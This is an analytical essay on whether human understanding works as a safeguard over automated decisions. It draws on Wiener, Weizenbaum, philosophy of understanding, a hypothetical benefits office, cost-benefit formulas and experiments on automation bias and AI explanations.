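# Human understanding as a safeguard in automated decisions

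## The argument and where it comes from

Many organisations let software make or recommend decisions about people, and most of them keep a person in the process who is supposed to understand what the software is doing. Gaining that understanding takes time, which costs money. The *safeguard argument* is that human understanding contributes to error correction, judgment and accountability, and is not only an expense. The *cost view* is that understanding is an expense, worth paying for only where it improves results more than other checks would. Understanding, or comprehension, means grasping how the parts of a matter depend on one another well enough to explain it, predict what a change would do and act on it. The dispute is decades older than modern AI. An early exchange appeared in the journal *Science* in 1960, partly about a program that played checkers.

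### Twenty minutes with a file

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office runs a system that compares what families declare with payroll records and recommends which payments to stop. An officer must approve each recommendation. The system recommends stopping one family's payment because the mother's income went over the limit in March. The officer can approve this with one click or first spend twenty minutes reading the file. If she reads it, she might discover that the March figure includes back pay for work done the previous autumn, which the software counted as a single month's wages. Or she might find nothing wrong, as she did on the previous two days.

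The officer is the *reviewer*, the person the office expects to approve, change or reject what the system produces. Her job is a form of *human oversight*, the supervision of a system by a person with authority to intervene. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to others who can question it and impose consequences. The office might have to explain to an appeals tribunal, for instance, why the family's money stopped. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or take a punishment for it, and it may hold without fault or knowledge. A court could order the office to cover the family's missed rent even if nobody there had been careless or could say how the mistake happened.

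On the cost view, the office should ask whether the twenty minutes of reading achieve enough to justify the time. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that the system makes 300 recommendations a day, that one in fifty is wrong, and that officers who read the whole file notice half of the errors. Reading then takes 100 hours a day and catches three errors, or about 33 hours per error. If the system improves until only one recommendation in 500 is wrong, each catch takes about 333 hours, even though the officers are just as good at noticing errors. A manager who reasons like this may care about the family and think the same hours would do more good in audits of random samples, in faster appeals, or in a telephone call to each family before the money stops. If she is right, insisting on the full reading leaves more families without money they are owed.

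She can also borrow a point from the other side. Rosenberg (1980), who was deeply worried about opaque software, observed in the MIT master's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that users of large systems often end up either doing the computer's work themselves or accepting its output uncritically. An officer who reads every file in full is close to doing the computer's work herself, so it is fair to ask why the office bought the system.

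A defender of the safeguard argument thinks this accounting leaves out most of what the officer does in the twenty minutes. Besides checking the March figure, she is finding out whether the income rule was ever meant to cover back pay, and learning enough to tell the family why the office made its decision. Even on a day when every recommendation is correct and she catches no errors, the practice will make her better able to read an unusual file next month than a colleague who has spent the year approving recommendations without checking them.

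### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the safeguard argument runs as follows.

1. Automated systems sometimes err or meet cases that nobody built them for.
2. Noticing this, deciding what to do about it and answering for the outcome each take understanding.
3. Nothing else does these jobs as well.
4. Understanding decays unless people use it.

*Conclusion:* an organisation that cuts the time people spend understanding its automated decisions removes a safeguard, even while results stay good.

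Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second combines three jobs that may need quite different amounts of understanding. "Deciding what to do" refers to *judgment*, the work left when rules, data or the system's output do not settle the matter. It includes asking whether the goal itself fits the case.

The two views disagree mainly over the third premise, which compares human understanding with other safeguards. Someone who holds the cost view can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion by pointing to a test, a proof, a long track record or a liability rule that does the job as well for less. The premise could also be true of one job and false of another. Random audits might be better than the officers at finding payroll mistakes but still leave no one able to tell a particular family why its money stopped.

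The fourth premise supports the words "even while results stay good". If it were false, the office could stop reading files today and start again when complaints rise. But if officers lose the ability in the meantime, the office can't restore it simply by spending money. The premise also partly supports the cost view. If officers who work alongside a good system come to understand the cases less well anyway, each twenty-minute reading is worth less than the calculation above assumed, and the money might do more elsewhere.

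The conclusion also has two limits. First, it establishes that something of value is lost, but not that keeping it is worth the expense. A firefighter at every machine would make a factory safer, yet factories do not post them. Second, a defender who says that good results prove nothing should say what would count as evidence against the argument. One reasonable test would be to insert known errors into the officers' queue and see whether officers who read the files catch more of them than a cheaper check does.

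### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that people can always interfere and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they have not put into it. He granted that people might eventually comprehend any machine they build. But a machine that works much faster than its makers think may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop the car. Wiener concluded that to avert disaster, understanding must develop "pari passu with the performance of the machine", meaning at the same pace.

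Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers program. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights would have best matched the wins, and used those from then on. After ten to twenty hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had supplied the list of factors and the procedure, but the program had set the winning weights. Wiener thought that such techniques generally cause designers and operators to lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

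The power to intervene does not make up for a lack of understanding, and Wiener explained why by comparing it to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand up, because he cannot sense his body's position. An officer who can override a decision but does not understand the file is in much the same state.

Most of Wiener's examples depend on speed, so they apply less well to the benefits office, where an officer could take twenty minutes over a payment. One slower example is closer. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, goes bankrupt with stock he cannot sell before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wrongly stopped payments could likewise pile up for months before anyone saw a pattern. But a simple cap on inventory would have saved the bottle maker without his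 understanding anything about the program. Wiener does not consider such substitutes for understanding, so he gives good reasons for the first premise and part of the second, but almost none for the third.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer specified. *The Original AI Doomer*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter piece dismissive of Wiener's warnings, quotes Samuel's sentence with its criticism of Wiener intact: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

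Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was right that every weight followed from rules he had written, but Wiener's claim was about foresight, and the author of a rule can be as surprised as anyone by its consequences. The disagreement bears on who should answer for a machine. If its intentions are always some programmer's, there is always a person to ask, though if Wiener is right, that person may not be able to say anything useful.

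Samuel never changed his mind. Commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", judged the fears largely unjustified given the good that computers had done, and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was appealing to track record, the kind of evidence the cost view relies on most. Twenty years of benefit do count against Wiener's more catastrophic passages, but they show little about whether operators could have coped when a system went wrong, which is where the danger lies according to the safeguard argument.

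### Arendt and Weizenbaum

Two years before Wiener's article, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt raised a broader worry in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958). Writing in the wake of Sputnik, she noted that scientists could state truths in formulas and confirm them in working technology, but could no longer express them in ordinary speech. People might permanently lose the ability to think and talk about things they could do. If know-how and thought separated for good, she wrote, people would become slaves less of their machines than of their know-how. She put this as a conditional and offered no proof that it had come true. Her concern was political, because people who live together decide what to do by talking, and they can't discuss what nobody can put into words. For example, a family can't argue with a decision if no one at the office can state it.

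Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chat program ELIZA, applied the worry to particular software. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he wrote that Dendral, which held expert knowledge of chemistry, and Mathlab, which held expert knowledge of applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who thinks a Mathlab result is wrong must be disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics, which the user can examine. He contrasted these with many programs that governments and armies relied on, which rested on no explicable theory. He called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", and his examples included systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Later debates on weapons took up a similar concern under the name *meaningful human control*. Weizenbaum's complaint does not depend on speed, because a patchwork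 is just as opaque to someone who has plenty of time to study it.

Weizenbaum thought that people could not challenge a computer's output if there was no theory behind it, because they would have nothing to agree or disagree with. Nobody would answer for the output either, and Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, quotes his verdict that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that such systems had outgrown their users' understanding yet become indispensable to them. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on his views, from *What computers shouldn't do*, updates the point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

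Weizenbaum's distinction also applies to benefits systems. A system that applies a published income rule resembles Mathlab, and the officer can check the rule. A system that scores families by patterns in past cases is closer to the patchworks. Weizenbaum accepted that patchworks could be made to "work" better (the scare quotes are his), so his objection does not depend on their being inaccurate. People who hold the cost view will find this frustrating, since accuracy is most of what they want from a system.

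### Why the argument came back

In 2025 and 2026 the amount of machine output grew quickly, but the time people have to read it did not. Systems now rewrite several functions of a large codebase from a short prompt, or condense a medical record into recommendations. Programmers talk of *comprehension debt*, the growing gap between what a system contains and what any person understands of it. The output has also become good enough to discourage checking. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, puts the strongest GPT-4 baseline of late 2023 at 39% and the leading model of 2026 at roughly 94%. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but concludes that better systems can weaken oversight because reviewers get less of the practice that reviewing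 requires.

Safety engineers have a version of the same problem. They write *assurance cases*, documented arguments with evidence that a system is dependable enough for a given use, and AI tools can now generate them at scale. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, fears that these documents will look coherent while no one grasps the risks. He generalises the principle from British nuclear regulation that those who decide must understand the relevant risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. He also cites four American agencies, including the National Security Agency, on a "software understanding gap", which AI has widened. The gap built up over decades as investment in producing software outstripped investment in understanding it.

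Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the closest modern statement of the whole argument in *Position*. They grant that AI assistance makes work faster and more accurate, but argue that users' own grasp of the task deteriorates meanwhile, because people who only receive finished answers stop building and testing their own explanations. This is the fourth premise, which Wiener's article lacks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had applied it to industrial operators in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Lin and colleagues add that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold instead of fading gradually. They illustrate this with a schematic curve that plots no measurements, so the threshold is still a hypothesis.

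They also argue that the erosion can persist even if the AI is always correct, because a reliable system gives people few chances to learn. That may well be true, but with such a system the benefits officer would have no mistakes to catch. Any case for her twenty minutes would have to rest on her other two jobs, deciding whether the rule fits this family and being able to tell them why.

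## What has to be understood, and how well

A benefits officer who spends twenty minutes on a file learns facts about one family and gains some grasp of how the income rule works. She may also get an idea of what the software does with payroll records, and she often comes to feel that the case makes sense. Not all of this helps her catch an error, judge whether the rule fits the case, or answer to a tribunal. Anyone who wants the office to spend staff time on understanding should be able to say which kind is needed and how much is enough.

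### Knowing, being told and feeling sure

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, holds that what people understand is always *dependency relations*, the ways in which some things change when others do. In one of his examples, a customer in a coffee shop knocks a table with her knee and a cup spills. Someone who understands the spill can identify the knock as its cause, rather than the music, the time of day or the colour of the cup. Grimm pictures dependency relations as a map whose points are variables and whose arrows show which variables affect which. Understanding the US House of Representatives takes the same kind of map as understanding the spill, but with far more arrows.

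A person can accept that the map is accurate without understanding it. The points on it can take different values, and someone who understands the map can work out how a change in one affects the others. The officer may know that the payment stopped because the mother's March income went over the limit. The officer understands this if she can also say what would have happened if the employer had paid the wages in the autumn, when the mother earned them.

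A person can receive an explanation without understanding it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on understanding (2021) gives the philosopher Alison Hills's example of someone who accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation as well as possessing it, and that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognise instances of it. By that standard, an officer who can repeat "the figure includes back pay" but could not spot back pay on a payslip does not understand the explanation.

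Philosophers disagree about how hard it is to pass understanding on. Some think understanding is like a skill, which nobody can pass on by talking. Others point to cases where it is easy, such as when a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once because she already has the concepts she needs. If they are right, a one-line note from the software could be enough for an officer who has handled hundreds of back-pay cases but useless to someone who started last week. That supports the cost view, since an experienced officer might not need twenty minutes, but only as long as the office has experienced officers.

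Feeling that one understands something is different from understanding it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people as well as a good one. Henk de Regt later answered this worry by separating the feeling from understanding itself, arguing that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm adds that nobody can tell by reflection alone whether their picture of the causes is accurate. A homeowner, for example, cannot work out just by thinking whether faulty wiring or something else burned the house down.

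### Simplifications that are true enough

Bloomfield, who worries about machine-written assurance documents, takes his idea of understanding from the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin. Elgin thinks understanding a topic largely means being able to use what one knows about it. In a passage Bloomfield quotes, she writes that someone who understands a proposition "knows how to wield it" for her own ends. So far, her view is close to Grimm's.

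She also thinks that the commitments making up an understanding are acceptable or unacceptable together. According to her summary of *True Enough* (2017), a scientist accepts the parts of the kinetic theory of gases because the theory as a whole is acceptable, not the other way around. An officer's understanding of a file is similar. The rule, the payslips, the employer's pay dates and the mother's statement support one another, and a figure that fits none of them stands out.

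Mutual support can mislead, however, as in Elgin's example of a well-crafted conspiracy theory. An account must also be tethered to the facts it concerns. If a reviewer reads only a system's summary of a case, and every part of that summary comes from the system, even perfect coherence gives her no independent reason to believe it.

Elgin's most disputed claim is that understanding often depends on statements that are not true, which she calls *felicitous falsehoods*. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the model shows how real gases behave and leaves out details that make no difference to the question. A review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions astronomers who treat planets as points with no size. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) goes further and argues that scientists ought to leave such details out, because too much information hides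 the pattern. When water drips from a tap, physicists can treat the narrowing stream as a vertical line and ignore gravity near the moment of breaking. The simplified equations show why different liquids take the same shape as a drop breaks off. Someone who calculated every detail of every drip might never notice this shared shape.

In *The truth about better understanding?*, Ross defends the opposing view that understanding requires truth, and argues that this view can account for the cases Elgin relies on. A reviewer does not have to settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that a simplification works in some cases and fails in others. Elgin's example is Snell's law of refraction, which is accurate only for materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. Similarly, an officer might work with the simplification that the system adds up what a family earned in a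 month. This is good enough for people on regular wages, but she needs to know that it fails for back pay, where relying on it would make her miss the error.

Grimm asks for more than Elgin in one respect, because he requires an accurate map that came from a reliable source. A person who happened to get the right answer by reading animal entrails would not understand anything. But Grimm does not require people to be able to articulate their understanding. In experiments he cites, infants of seven to ten months looked longer when a beanbag flew out from behind a screen and nobody turned out to be there. They seem to have grasped that a thrown object depends on a thrower, although they cannot say so. A veteran officer who senses that a file is wrong but can't say why may be in a similar position. She could well catch the error but could not explain the decision to a tribunal, so accountability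 requires her to articulate her understanding, while error correction may not.

### What the officer can leave to others

What counts as adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what it is about and what it is for (Zhu, Lu and Ding, *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, 2026). A materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things.

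There are at least four things to understand about an automated decision. The first is the subject matter, which for the officer means the income rules and the ways employers pay people. The second is the system's inner workings, such as its code or, if it learns from data, its learned numerical weights. The third is the system's limits, meaning the kinds of case in which its output is unreliable. The fourth is the reasons for the particular decision, which here are the figures and the rule that led the system to recommend stopping this family's payment.

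To catch the mistake about March, the officer has to know what back pay is and see that the recommendation rests on the March total. Ideally, she also knows that the system counts wages in the month they arrive, but she does not have to read the code. To decide whether the income rule ought to apply to back pay, she has to know the rule and its purpose. To tell the mother why the money stopped, she needs the reasons for the decision. Someone can understand a cause without knowing its mechanism, as in Grimm's example of a cook whose eyes water while he chops carrots and onions. The cook can understand that the onions are responsible even if he knows nothing about the chemistry of onions or eyes.

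The safeguard argument rarely requires a reviewer to understand a system's inner workings, so it holds even if nobody can follow every calculation in a modern neural network. Engineers, too, routinely use components without studying every layer beneath them. But somebody still has to find out where the system fails and tell the reviewer. That may take a specialist who knows the inner workings, or a good programme of tests.

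Systems that learn from data are harder to fit into this picture. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that when scientists try to understand the world through models they cannot see into, they are held back mainly by a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence *link uncertainty*. In a later paper she adds that the higher-level features a model relies on matter more than the inner details of how it works. Her link is much like Elgin's tether, since it ties the model to the world.

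Suppose the office bought a model that scores families by how likely they are to have been overpaid, and that frequent changes of address raise the score. On Sullivan's view, investigators could learn something about overpayment without tracing any of the model's weights, by checking whether families who move often are overpaid more often, and why.

One objection is that this gives only a weak kind of understanding. The investigators learn that two things go together but must find the explanation by other means, because it is hard to get one from a model without knowing how it works. The officer also needs to know why *this* family received a high score, which good evidence about families in general doesn't tell her. If the score combines hundreds of features, she can't state the reasons for the decision without some account of how the model works. The claim that she can ignore the inside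 of the system is therefore strong for software that applies a published rule but considerably weaker for a learned score. Software that generates explanations is meant to help with this, but only experiments can show whether reviewers do better with it.

### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues have tried to define how much understanding is enough. Their *Cognitive Integrity Threshold* is the least understanding a person working with AI assistance must keep, in a given field and role, for oversight to remain meaningful. The threshold applies to the person's ability to maintain and update a mental model of the task, including its logic and the limits within which the system operates safely.

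They divide this ability into three capacities. *Verification* is proving an output wrong by finding unsupported steps or contradictions that fluent language hides. *Reconstruction* is rebuilding the reasoning, with its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an automated summary. *Boundary awareness* is recognising when evidence is missing, or when a case is too ambiguous or risky to proceed, and stopping or referring it to someone else. In their view, strength in one capacity cannot make up for the loss of another.

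People need to understand much less than they would to do the whole job by hand. A software developer must be able to reason about how a program could fail and which conditions must always hold, but need not memorise the programming language's syntax. Doctors must be able to list possible diagnoses, notice contradictions and know when to escalate, even if they could not diagnose patients without AI.

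People must show these capacities without assistance, because the question is whether they can still reason when the assistance is missing, late or in dispute. Lin and colleagues group their proposed tests by profession. The table matches some of these tests to the capacities they seem best suited to measure, and adds hypothetical versions for the benefits office.

| Capacity | Unaided tests in medicine and software | In the benefits office |
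|---|---|---|
| Verification | Review a patient's chart that contains inserted errors; diagnose a planted bug | Find the miscounted back pay in an altered file |
| Reconstruction | List the possible diagnoses without a summary; trace the causes of a past software failure | Work out the March income from the payslips and say which rule applies |
| Boundary awareness | Decide when to escalate a case with incomplete evidence | Refuse to approve a stopped payment when one employer's records are missing |

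The tests are the most useful part of the proposal, since an office could start using them next week. The threshold has much less support, and the sudden collapse below it is still a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues give no pass mark for any profession and no data on how performance changes as understanding declines.

It matters whether they are right about the collapse. Researchers could test officers with different amounts of recent practice and compare their understanding with the share of inserted errors they catch. If detection dropped sharply below some level of understanding, the office would have good reason to keep every officer well above that level. If detection declined gradually, there would be no natural minimum, and the office would choose a level by weighing the cost of practice against the errors it prevents, as the cost view recommends.

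The claim that the capacities cannot compensate for one another is also doubtful when applied to a group. An officer who is quick to notice oddities but poor at reconstruction can pass strange files to a colleague who is good at reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues describe collective understanding as the work of people who have complementary knowledge, can find one another's expertise and can examine their disagreements. Lin and colleagues themselves suggest, in an appendix, treating cognitive integrity as a property of groups as well as individuals. An office might therefore meet the standard even if no single officer does, provided the right people are available when a bad file arrives.

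A person whose capacity is above the threshold may not use it. Lin and colleagues distinguish the loss of capacity from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output in place of one's own checking. An officer can have either problem without the other, since she may be sceptical of the system but no longer able to work out what went wrong, or able to work it out but too trusting to try. The tests show what officers can do when they know they are being tested, which may be more than they do on an ordinary day with 300 files to clear.

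### Why self-report is poor evidence

People are bad at judging how well they understand things. Asking officers to confirm that they understand each decision before they approve it is easier than testing them, but officers could be wrong even if they answer honestly, as most probably would.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), a series of twelve studies, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. In the basic design, participants rated their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks on a seven-point scale. They rated it again after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, and once more after answering a question that tested whether they knew the mechanism. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the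 initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories, and most robust for things with visible mechanisms. In later work that the Stanford entry describes, Keil notes that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong.

These studies used everyday objects and mainly measured how people rated their own understanding, so they do not show how much a trained reviewer overestimates her grasp of a benefits file. They do show that people's confidence in their understanding can drop sharply within minutes when someone asks for the details. Bloomfield expects the same of reviewers in safety engineering, who may mistake familiarity or a tool's fluent output for understanding until someone asks them to explain the assumptions. Lin and colleagues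 suggest this could happen because fluent answers may lead people to stop checking when an answer sounds right instead of when it has passed a test.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extend the worry to research, arguing that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand more of the world than they do. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they describe an illusion of breadth, in which researchers think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis but consider only those the tools can test. They ran no experiment and don't estimate how common the illusions are. An officer in the benefits office who reads only the files the system flags could easily have a similar illusion, believing she knows the full range of families' circumstances when she has never seen the cases the system passes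 over.

A signed statement that the officer has read and understood the file shows very little, because an officer who mistakenly believes they understand it would sign too. Elgin's account of objectivity suggests a better standard. She calls a procedure objective, roughly, if any qualified person using it would get the same result within a margin of error. Counting how many inserted errors an officer finds should meet this standard, since two examiners would get about the same number. Bloomfield's proposed Understanding Basis, a documented case that people understand enough for a given decision, would need this kind of evidence to be worth much.

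Asking for an explanation is better than asking for a rating, since trying to explain made Rozenblit and Keil's participants more modest about their understanding. But Zhu and colleagues warn that an assessor may mistake a rehearsed answer for understanding, and someone may also, like Grimm's infants, grasp a connection without being able to put it into words. A sensible test would ask for reasons, and would also change a detail in the file and ask what follows. If officers who read every file in full did no better on this test than colleagues who had only skimmed the summaries, the extra reading the office paid for would have given them a feeling of understanding without improving what they understood.

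## Whether understanding helps a reviewer catch a system's errors

Catching an error takes several steps, and understanding helps with some more than others. The benefits officer may understand the income rule, know that the software counts wages in the month they arrive, and still approve the mistake about March.

### Four steps to a correction

The reviewer first has to suspect that something is wrong with this particular file. If she knows that the system handles irregular wages badly, a sudden jump in March gives her a reason to stop. A warning on her screen that the family's income had doubled would give her the same reason, and she wouldn't need to understand the system. Workload and habit also matter. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people who use medical decision software are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, when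 they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

Next she has to find the error. Understanding probably helps most at this step, because she must recognise back pay among ordinary wages. She also needs the payslips and enough time to read them, since even a payroll expert could not find the error from the system's summary alone.

Once the reviewer knows that the March figure is wrong, she still has to find the right one by working out which months the wages belong to and whether the rule lets her spread them. A reviewer who understands only half of this may replace a correct recommendation with a mistake of her own.

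Finally, the reviewer has to be able to impose the correction, which depends mostly on her authority. If the software closes the case after a deadline, or her supervisor marks her down for every override, understanding the file well makes little difference. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists power over the system, fitting intentions and access to the relevant information as conditions of effective oversight.

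The chances of success at the four steps multiply. If the officer succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, given that she succeeded at the one before, she corrects about 66% of the errors that reach her. If she suspects only 15% of them but her success rate at the other three steps is unchanged, she corrects about 11%. Perfect knowledge of payroll law would then raise the figure to 15% at most, because she never looks at the other files closely enough to use it.

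### What a review is worth

A simple formula gives the value of reviewing one case, compared with letting the system decide alone:

*value per case = e·h·L − (1 − e)·f·K − c*

Here *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error, and *L* is the loss she avoids by doing so. Reviewers also override correct outputs; *f* is the chance of this, and *K* is the harm it does. The last term, *c*, is the cost of the review.

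Suppose that wrongly stopping a family's payment does 10,000 worth of harm, in any currency, because the family may lose its home. Wrongly continuing a payment costs the office 2,000, and the officer does this by overruling 1% of correct recommendations. Her twenty minutes cost 20. These numbers are invented, and the table shows what they imply for different error rates and officers.

| Error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*h*) | Loss avoided | Harm from wrong overrides | Cost of review | Value per case |
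|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 120 | 19.60 | 20 | gains about 80 |
| 2% | 10% | 20 | 19.60 | 20 | loses about 20 |
| 0.2% | 60% | 12 | 19.96 | 20 | loses about 28 |

The first two rows support the safeguard argument. The system and the twenty minutes are the same in both, but the review produces a gain or a loss depending on the share of errors the officer can correct. It breaks even when she corrects about 20% of them. If understanding raises her correction rate from 10% to 60%, it is worth 100 per case, and an office that counts only the minutes it takes will badly undervalue it.

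The third row supports the cost view. When only one recommendation in 500 is wrong, even an officer who corrects every error loses the office about 20 per case, so no amount of understanding can make the full review worth its cost. With these numbers, a perfect reviewer is worth having only if the error rate is above roughly 0.4%. The result also depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrongly stopped payment did more than about 33,000 worth of harm, the officer in the third row would be worth her time.

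The average error rate can also mislead, because errors may be concentrated in a small group of files. Suppose they all fall among the 5% of families with irregular wages. The error rate in that group is then 4%, and reviewing only those files gains about 200 per file, or 10 per case across the whole queue, whereas reviewing every file would lose 28 per case. To choose those files, somebody has to know where the system fails. That person could be an engineer or an auditor instead of the officer, so the example supports paying for someone in the organisation to understand the system more than it supports paying for every officer to understand it.

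The formula leaves out some benefits of review, such as deciding whether the rule suits the case and explaining the decision to the mother. An officer who notices the back-pay fault may also get it fixed for every family, which makes *L* much larger than one family's loss. But the formula may overstate the value of review too, because it compares review with no check at all, and a cheaper check might catch as many errors. And *h* probably falls along with *e*, since people look less carefully for errors they rarely find. At an error rate of 0.2%, an officer who catches one error in ten loses the office about 38 per case. A more accurate system can therefore make review worth less, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

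Everything then depends on what *h* is in practice and whether understanding raises it.

### Automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two errors people make when they rely on a machine. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, someone follows the machine's wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that includes both. The officer who approves the stopped payment makes a commission error. If the system had missed a real overpayment and she had missed it too, she would have made an omission error.

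Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affects monitoring in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had only the instruments, while others also had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that they knew to be accurate. The psychologists concluded, in a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes, that automated cues seem to make people less likely to seek other information or to process all the information they have.

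*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports similar behaviour among medical students. In a simulated prescribing system, 120 students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine cases, sometimes with correct alerts, sometimes with incorrect ones and sometimes with none. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38 to 47%, depending on how complex the case was and whether the student was interrupted. Incorrect alerts increased missed errors by 25 to 33%, and students accepted false alerts 52 to 66% of the time. The alerts would do good overall if they were usually right, but a hospital could not count on the students to protect patients when the alerts were wrong.

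These experiments count against the assumption that a person in the process will catch the machine's errors. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because the researchers varied the quality of the automation, not what the participants understood. Skitka's participants had the training and instruments they needed to reject bad advice, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain their errors. They did not use what they knew, often failing at the first of the four steps.

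Later work has confirmed that the problem persists with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. In 2026, *NEJM AI* published a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with physicians trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. The title of Qazi's paper announces the same result. General education in how AI works is evidently not enough to prevent this bias.

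### Explanations that increased agreement

If reviewers lack understanding, an obvious remedy is to have the software explain its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. The tasks were to decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Earlier experiments had often used an AI much more accurate than its users, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI and unassisted people were about equally accurate, and they paid a bonus that, on the review tasks, nobody could earn by copying the AI.

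Some participants saw the AI's answer with a number showing how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For a review, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For a logic question, participants saw a short argument for the answer, which the researchers had based on a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks. Explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it in both cases. Even when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases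 by hand, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews.

The book reviews were an exception. On these, people who saw an explanation for the AI's chosen answer did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, and that people relied on it less after seeing several obvious ones. If so, the participants' own understanding of the reviews protected them from being persuaded.

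*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing understanding itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weight it gave each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw the same facts about the apartments, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models nearly always made the same prediction.

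Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, so they had some grasp of how it worked and could say roughly what it would predict for an apartment they had never seen. That counts as a modest form of understanding by the standard Grimm proposes, which is being able to foresee how a change in one thing affects another.

Seeing the model's weights did not help people catch its worst error. The model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it did not account for the relation between the two numbers. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this price *less* than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with prices closer to the American average found the same result. This counts against the view that seeing how a system works makes people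 better at noticing its failures.

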